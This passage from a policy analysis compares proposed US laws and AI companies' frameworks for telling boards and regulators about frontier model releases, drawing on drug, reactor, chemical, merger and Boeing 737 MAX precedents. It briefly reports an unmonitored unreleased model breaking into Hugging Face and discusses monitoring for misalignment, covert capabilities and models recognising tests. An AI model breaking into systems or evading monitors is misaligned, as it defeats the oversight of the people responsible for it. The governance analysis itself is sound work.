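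The bills also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR bars a model's release until someone approves it, so a slow regulator delays launches. If a law gives the regulator a power to object, models can launch when it doesn't act in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models but let the requirement lapse at a deadline. The institute observes that such a rule binds companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

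Testing capacity also depends on who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, and a private industry of assessors takes time to build. The institute argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover. But a government evaluator would have to compete with those companies on pay for the same scarce specialists.

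According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft's biggest problem is its delayed start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would not face the main testing duties until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no new routine source of information for deciding when to do so.

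### Amodei's principles for legislation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked Congress for rules stricter than the June order. That month he called for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In a framework published at the same time, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for these dangers, show how they have reduced the risks, publish their findings, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results.

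According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The lower compute threshold and the spending test would catch efficiently trained models and well-funded start-ups that California's law can miss. Testing would be independent, and the government could delay or block a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

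By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had extended the list to five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators, all of which would give overseers more information. The law would also set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. To enforce these limits, a regulator would have to know how capabilities are growing between releases and how much of the research AI is doing, which no launch report can supply.

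The SAFE draft comes closest to this list. It would let CAISI require companies to state and follow limits on capability growth or development inputs, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic and its competitors would all have to follow these rules, but Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so it might find a legal duty easier to meet. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, particularly the thresholds, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong. Anthropic is also taking a real risk by asking for a regulator with power to block its own products.

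### The competitiveness objection

The main argument against compulsory review is that it would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions of June 2026 could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad.

Delay hurts AI developers because models go out of date quickly. The LessWrong commentary describes 90 days as longer than a product cycle. If a model leads the market for about three months, a 30-day wait could use up a third of that time. The wait also affects only companies within the government's reach. Four days after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, and CAISI could assess that model only after anyone could download it.

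How much a review delays a release depends on how the review works. Agencies can test while a company is still adding safeguards and preparing the launch, so 30 days of access need not mean 30 days of delay. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners immediately and was released broadly 12 days later. A delay of that length is easy to justify if testing prevents a serious accident, but hard to justify if officials have no clear question to answer. Amodei accepts much of the concern about China. He opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine slower development with export controls and safety talks with China.

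Opponents of a mandate also argue that voluntary testing is already enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which companies would give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without any new law. This would work well with cooperative companies, but the government would have no recourse if a company declined to share a model, as some apparently did in Britain, or shared one and then ignored the testers' findings. Just Security argues instead that the June order's benchmark is a sound basis for review, but that the administration has undermined it by refusing to make review binding.

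The James Madison Institute also warns that any government power to stop a release will become a political tool of whichever administration holds it. The Center for American Progress shares this fear, and imagines a president giving early access to one party's national committee before an election, or holding back a model while a favoured competitor launches. But the Center thinks the government can already block releases, and that this power is more dangerous while its rules are secret. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override.

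## What company safety frameworks promise boards and safety committees

Most rules about what a developer's directors learn before a release come from the developer's own safety framework. The effect of these rules depends heavily on their wording. If directors must "approve" a release, they can stop it by not acting. If management only has to "share" its decision, directors may learn about the release after it has happened. If directors "can review" a decision, they need to know it is being made before they can review it.

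### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, relies mainly on a Risk Report that covers all of the company's public models together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each new model. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report, other staff criticise it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans.

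The board receives the report only after the two officials have made their decision. They must then "promptly share" the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the directors, but the policy does not define "promptly". Including the feedback is a strength because it lets directors see what the company's own experts disputed.

The directors can also receive a lot of detail. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A director can question a specific claim much more easily than a general assurance that the model is safe.

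The schedule is the weaker part. If Anthropic publishes a report on 30 August that covers its models as of 1 August, a model released on 2 August is left out, and the next report may not be due until the end of February, nearly seven months after that launch. If the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release. But the duty to share documents with the board mentions only Risk Reports, so directors might have to read the public version of that analysis.

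Some internal models also need a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic had determined this about Claude Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before outside partners got access. However, Anthropic decides when it has made the determination, so it also controls when the 30 days start.

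### Outside reviewers and staff reports

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the overall risk. Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy only for legal reasons. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

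These reviewers would normally comment too late to affect the first decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to publish their comments, so the comments might appear more than five weeks after the executives decided. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board's review, and may later require this.

Staff provide another check. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and some of them will know if it leaves out an important test. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. If an employee's report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two officials who approved the release, at least one of the people who receive it must be a director.

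### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect a majority of its directors. The trust receives the same Risk Reports, decisions and internal feedback as the board, and is entitled to regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy does not entitle the board to such briefings, so the trustees may hear about a model in training before the directors do.

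The April 2026 version of the policy formalised these briefings and gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). The power to request a review is especially useful because it does not depend on how capable the model is or how much the company has redacted. The trustees can also comment publicly at the end of the annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026).

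The policy does not give the trust a veto over ordinary releases. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, which matters a great deal in the long run but is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI links its reports to individual deployments, so it produces the main evidence before release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report must describe how someone could cause severe harm with it, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The framework also applies to AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems.

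Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

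The board's Safety and Security Committee is "given visibility into processes". It can review decisions and require reports from management, and the full board may reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases". None of this guarantees that the committee will see the Capabilities Report before a launch. Once the advisory group had finished its work and the chief executive had approved the model, OpenAI could release it and brief the committee the following week without breaking the framework.

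| | Anthropic (July 2026 version) | OpenAI (April 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Capabilities Report and, if needed, Safeguards Report for a particular deployment |
| Who reviews it | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
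| What the board receives without asking | The decision, the report and internal feedback | "Visibility" into processes |
| When the board receives it | Promptly after the decision | No time given |
| Board's stated power over a decision | Must approve if the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | May reverse any decision |
| Who approves changes to the framework | The board, in consultation with the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation |
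| Notice to a government before release | None promised | None promised |

Anthropic's directors have a stronger right to documents, while OpenAI's have a more explicit power to overrule management. A board needs both, and it needs the documents before launch. Directors at either company could ask for this, and they have legal duties to monitor serious risks regardless of what their company's framework promises.

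It is sensible to let executives decide because they know the model better than part-time directors do and can act quickly when a fault appears. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Sending the directors the evidence a week before launch would leave the decision with the executives and still give the board time to object.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

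Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, calls for approval by committees of staff. When a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company writes a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version names internal councils, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, and not the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

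Under the framework, Google DeepMind would also "aim to" share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is more than Anthropic and OpenAI promise in their frameworks, but Google DeepMind itself judges whether the risk is unmitigated. All three companies also have testing agreements with the US government, so officials may learn about a model in ways the frameworks do not mention.

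Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. This promise does not require xAI to notify anyone of an ordinary release.

### When a competitor moves first

Both Anthropic and OpenAI account for the possibility that a less careful competitor will release a dangerous model. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other companies did. It then dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

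Anthropic may now justify a release partly by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its own models add relatively little danger given the risks that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the report as a way for Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Directors could therefore have to decide whether to approve a report that contains that warning.

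The policy requires extra analysis of competitors when the company relies "partly" on this argument, but it requires the board's approval only when the argument's role is "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two officials who approve the report may also decide whether it needs the board's approval.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

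OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to show that they are. The clause does not require the board's consent.

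The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor sets a minimum, but possibly a low one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on an invented scale of 0 to 100, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still meet the requirement. The condition on overall risk might prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. A board that had to approve the change could at least ask why 70 was not feasible.

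### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has powers from outside the Preparedness Framework. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the change subject to conditions.

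Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the non-profit. It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's framework. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee is separate from the joint safety board that OpenAI once had with Microsoft.

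The conditions also allow the committee's chair, who sits on the non-profit's board but not on the company's, to observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. They entitle him to the information that directors regularly receive and to safety and security material regularly sent to board committees.

This prevents management from telling the company's directors something and keeping it from the chair, but it does not help if management tells neither. The committee can demand a particular report under the Preparedness Framework, but it has to know that a release is near to ask in time. A rule requiring management to send every Capabilities Report to the committee when it sends the report to the advisory group would solve this problem.

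### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

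1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

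The accord's fourth layer would improve on both frameworks. At Anthropic, the two officials who approve a Risk Report also send it to the board. Under the accord, the board committee would hear from both the people who run the controls and the auditors who check them. If an auditor found that monitoring had failed for a week, the directors could compare the auditor's account with management's.

The accord sets no deadlines for these reports and no penalties for companies that fail to produce them. It also does not require the committee to see anything before a launch. Even an auditor who starts by the end of December, as the White House expects, might not report until several more models have come out. The committee's independence will vary from company to company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so the directors on its committee would depend on him for their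 seats.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch agreement that makes industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, and they are specific enough that legislators could add dates and fines without redesigning them.

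### Embedded evaluators

All the channels described so far depend on someone in the company sending a report. An embedded evaluator works inside the company but for an outside organisation, and can look for evidence directly. This autumn Amodei called for companies to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not its competitors did. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

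OpenAI started its own programme the same month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

An on-site evaluator with access to internal systems and staff can help with the completeness problem. They may be able to find out during development whether the company hid a missing result or never ran the test, whereas the Illinois auditor will report only once a year.

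The independence of this channel depends on the agreement between the company and the evaluator. OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure place to do it, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Timing could matter a great deal. If an evaluator found a serious fault 14 days before a launch but had to wait 60 days to publish (invented figures), the public would learn of it 46 days after the launch. The delay would do much less harm if the evaluator could tell the board committee immediately, so a right to contact directors without management's permission is probably the most useful term an agreement could contain.

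Embedded evaluators have weaknesses too. The company gives them access voluntarily and could end the arrangement. They may also grow close to the staff they work beside, or hope for a job with the company. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which suggests that it takes this problem seriously.

### What a written promise can prove

A published framework lets overseers check whether they have received what the company promised. Anthropic, for example, has promised its board the internal feedback on each Risk Report, so a director who does not receive it can ask why. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside organisation to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could confirm that a report reached the board promptly, but it does not assess whether the report was right or whether the directors read it.

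A promise also depends on the company recognising when it applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An advisory group or board committee cannot review a warning that the company's systems never produced. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

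A model's capabilities can also advance faster than a company updates its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest risk level. It also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it had already concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

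The pause shows that the promise had some effect. But the lack of safeguard standards had been known for 16 months, and OpenAI had to set them while the model was in development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents could give a board evidence much earlier than a Capabilities Report does, although the company was still working on the rules for them.

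The people who carry out a framework can change even when its text does not. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. An outsider could not tell from the framework whether it does, but a director could find out by asking who wrote the latest Capabilities Report and whom they report to.

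Companies can rewrite their promises too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several changes strengthened oversight, including the trust's new powers, but the July version narrowed the group of employees guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each new version, so outsiders can at least see what it altered.

It is also unclear how many of these promises the law would enforce. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic both handle the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European code. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go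 beyond the law.

A company that failed to send its board a promised report might therefore break its voluntary policy without violating the framework that California enforces. The state could still act if the company had made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General would first have to find out that the board never received the report.

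## Notification rules for aircraft, drugs, reactors and other products

AI developers mostly write their own rules on what to tell directors and officials before a release. Makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors work under rules that governments have revised over decades, often after people died. These rules differ in what a company must send, how long it must wait, whether the company or the regulator has to prove its case, and which later changes need a new report.

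### Drug trials and drug approval

American law bars a company from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, even to the doctors who would test it. To get an exemption, the company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the application must cover animal studies and any earlier use in humans, how the company makes the drug, and detailed plans for the proposed trials, including the investigators' qualifications. The company must then wait 30 calendar days before starting a trial.

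A drug trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The company therefore doesn't need explicit approval, and a slow reviewer can't delay it. But the reviewer has the evidence before the first volunteer takes the drug. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a report before employees start using it, rather than before the public launch.

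This system is weakest once a trial is under way. In the preamble to its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA acknowledged that reviewers have little time to decide and that companies could significantly change a trial's direction or scope "without any advance notice to FDA". The agency gave this as a reason it should be able to impose a hold quickly.

The FDA is now trying to speed up first trials in humans, partly because China and Australia complete them faster. In a pilot that the FDA (2026) opened in September, reviewers look at parts of an application as the company finishes them, before the 30-day waiting period begins, to find problems early enough to avoid a hold. American AI companies also complain that review helps Chinese competitors. The FDA has responded to that kind of complaint by starting its review earlier while keeping the waiting period.

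To sell a drug, a company must submit much more, including reports on all its studies, even those from other countries. The FDA can refuse to begin its review if the application is incomplete. Once it accepts an application, it takes 6 to 10 months to decide, according to its *Step 4*. Reviewers from each discipline examine their own part of the evidence, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The burden of proof is on the company. The FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)* lists what the agency must be able to decide, including whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

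Inspections and a public register both help with the completeness problem. Companies must certify that they follow the rules for registering certain trials and reporting their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Missing results are easy to notice when a trial is registered, which removes much of the uncertainty that Dye described. No comparable register exists for dangerous-capability tests of AI models.

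Approval does not end the reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts later changes by how much they could affect the drug's safety or effectiveness:

- A change with substantial potential for harm, such as a new formula, needs approval before the company distributes the altered drug.
- A change with moderate potential needs 30 days' notice. The company must hold the product back if the FDA replies within that time that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
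- A change with minimal potential, such as removing a colouring, goes into the next annual report.

A drug company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the product, even when it only has to report the change afterwards. It can add or strengthen a safety warning as soon as the FDA receives its notice. A drug with a different active ingredient needs a new application. A company can also ask the FDA to approve in advance the tests for a future change and the results it must achieve, and may then be able to use a lighter form of reporting. This could suit AI developers, who update their models often and could agree on the tests before they know what each update will contain.

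### Changes to nuclear plants

A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its owner makes many changes that nobody foresaw when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner must use eight criteria set by the NRC to decide whether a change needs prior approval. A change that meets any one of them needs approval.

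Four of the criteria concern a more than minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the plant's safety analysis already covers. Two more apply to changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. Another protects the design limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last applies when the owner departs from the method it used in the safety analysis.

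Without the criterion on methods, an owner could make a risky change look harmless by calculating its effects differently. Without further approval, an owner may use a new method only if the NRC has already approved it for that purpose, and may adjust the existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially unchanged. The same problem arises when an AI developer replaces its virology test between two models, because a lower score could come from the new test rather than from a safer model.

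A reactor's owner must write down why each change made without approval did not need it, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If an AI company replaced its leading model every three months, a report on that schedule could arrive after the company had replaced its model eight times. The owner also compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes earlier changes, so small increases in risk could in principle add up.

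The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information companies send to the NRC, and the records they must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This covers omissions as well as false statements. A licensee must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health, safety or security.

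That last duty has a large gap, because it covers only information the licensee has identified as significant. A company that fails to recognise a warning does not violate the rule. A similar rule for AI would have the same problem when a developer underestimates a model, as OpenAI did with the one that broke into Hugging Face.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed giving plant owners more freedom under new rules, which it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that owners could use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor, to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk. They could also adopt some new analytical methods without separate approval if the NRC had already approved their programme for checking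 such methods. The NRC would then review how a company checks that its calculations are credible, rather than reviewing each calculation.

The proposal partly reflects experience at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where some changes that needed approval during construction may not have mattered for safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to give the commissioners a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The same approach would be harder to justify for AI, because developers of a newly trained model have nothing like the decades of failure records that nuclear engineers have for similar pumps and valves.

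### New chemicals and the end of approval by default

A company that wants to make or import a new industrial chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA requires the available data on the chemical's structure, production volume, intended use, release into the environment and human exposure. Exemptions or lighter requirements apply to some chemicals, including those made or imported for research and development or in low volumes.

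According to EPA's *What Information Must be Submitted about New Chemical Substances?*, a company submitting a new chemical for review must send all the health and environmental data that it, its parent company or its affiliates possess, and describe any other data it could reasonably find. If relevant new data appear during the review, the company has ten days to send them. A similar rule for frontier models would bar a developer from reporting good test results and then withholding bad ones that arrive during the review.

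These are duties to report existing data, and the EPA can order new tests if the data are inadequate. Until 2016, the agency typically dropped chemicals with inadequate data from further review, and manufacture could start once the notice period ended, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), a campaign group. A company could therefore benefit from knowing little about its own product.

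Congress reversed this in 2016. According to the EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the agency must now make a finding on the safety of every new chemical before it reaches the market. If the EPA lacks enough information, it must prohibit or limit the chemical to reduce any unreasonable risk, so missing evidence counts against the company. The company still files a notice, but the law now works as an approval rule. The EPA (2016) wrote that the amendment had "changed the fundamental nature" of its review.

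The drawback has been delay. The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis* counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 (about 92%) had passed the 90-day limit. The council is an industry lobby with an interest in faster approvals, and its count does not show how many of the delays came from incomplete applications. Even so, the backlog suggests that a legal deadline does little when the agency cannot meet it and the product cannot go ahead without a decision. The MONITOR Act's approval rule for advanced AI models would risk the same delays.

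The agency must also review nearly all claims that a chemical's identity is confidential and at least a quarter of other confidentiality claims. Companies generally cannot keep the findings of health and safety studies secret. By contrast, an AI developer in California can redact its published safety documents without sending the state the full version.

A company must give another 90 days' notice before putting a chemical to a use that the EPA has designated as significant and new. This rule is a useful precedent for AI because it applies even if the chemical itself has not changed. An AI model may become much more dangerous without further training if a company first offers it as a chatbot and later lets it run laboratory equipment.

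### Large mergers and the documents directors saw

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. They must usually wait 30 days before completing the deal, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If either agency asks for more information, the wait normally continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, so a company that answers slowly delays its own merger.

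If the agencies do nothing, the merger can proceed. To block it, they normally have to persuade a court. They can still challenge a merger after the waiting period, but it is hard to separate two companies that have combined their factories and staff, much as it is hard to recall an AI model's weights.

The most useful part of the filing for an overseer of AI is the requirement to submit studies and reports, written by or for the companies' officers and directors, that evaluate the deal's effects on competition, markets and market shares. Officials can read what executives told their board, which may be franker than anything the companies would write for a regulator. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to submit the presentation on which its executives based their decision to release a model.

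Omitting such a document can be expensive, even if the merger does no harm. In 1999 an investment fund run by Blackstone agreed to pay $2.785 million for leaving one out of a filing. The partner who had written the missing document and certified the filing as complete agreed to pay $50,000. Personal liability gives whoever signs a report a reason to check whether anything is missing.

### How the regimes compare

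Aircraft certification has no fixed waiting period. A manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves a design, and must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness standards. The application for a large airliner is valid for five years, and certification often takes most of that time. The FAA delegates much of its own work to authorised employees of the manufacturer.

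| Regime | What the company sends | Waiting period | Who must prove the case | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Animal studies, manufacturing data, trial plans | 30 days | The company supplies evidence; the FDA must act to stop the trial | Under the 1987 rules, a company could make some major changes without advance notice |
| Drug approval | Reports on all studies, manufacturing data, proposed labelling | 6 to 10 months for the review | Company | Prior approval, 30 days' notice or annual report, depending on the risk |
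| Aircraft type certificate | Design data, safety assessments, test results | Until the FAA finds that the design complies | Company | Major changes need data and approval; minor ones follow a simpler procedure |
| Changes to nuclear plants | Full case for changes that need approval; summaries of the rest | Until approval, where the plant needs it | Company | Eight criteria decide which changes need approval |
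| New chemicals | All health and environmental data held, plus production and exposure data | At least 90 days and until the EPA decides | EPA must make a safety finding; weak evidence leads to limits | Another 90 days' notice for designated new uses |
| Large mergers | Details of the deal and the companies, and documents written for directors | Usually 30 days, longer if officials ask for more | Government | A materially different deal may need a new filing |

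Delegation lets the FAA use the expertise of the people who know an aircraft best, and the agency would need far more staff without it. But it also means that an important warning may have to pass through people the manufacturer pays. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this can go wrong even under a regime that requires approval.

### How MCAS changed during development

The MAX was an update of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, and the FAA approved the new model in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

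Boeing first designed MCAS for an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It would activate only at both a high g-force and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate in ordinary flight and move the stabiliser again after the pilots had corrected it.

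MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the plane had two. After the change, a faulty sensor alone could trigger MCAS, which was not possible under the original design.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report (2019) that the pilots had countered repeated nose-down commands without knowing what was causing them. Boeing's manuals did not mention MCAS, the software issuing those commands. The committee also found that faults in the repair of a sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's response contributed to the crash. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated after another sensor failure on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

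### What the FAA's staff knew

The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that Boeing, in early briefings to the FAA, described MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore gave it little attention. When Boeing expanded the function in 2016, it sent the FAA no certification documents explaining the change.

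The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expanded function, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not. Boeing could accurately say that it had informed people at the FAA, but a notification works only if it reaches the staff who make the decision it concerns.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, also found that none of the documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. A reader would have had to combine information from several places to see the danger. An AI developer could create a similar problem by reporting a model's hacking ability in one document and its unsupervised access to company systems in another.

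The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report (2020) describes how Boeing's interests affected what it disclosed. Minutes of a 2013 meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Participants proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to the existing trim system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

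In March 2016, the month Boeing approved the expansion of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The officials agreed without knowing about the expansion. Federal prosecutors later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, alleging that two of its technical pilots had misled those officials. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

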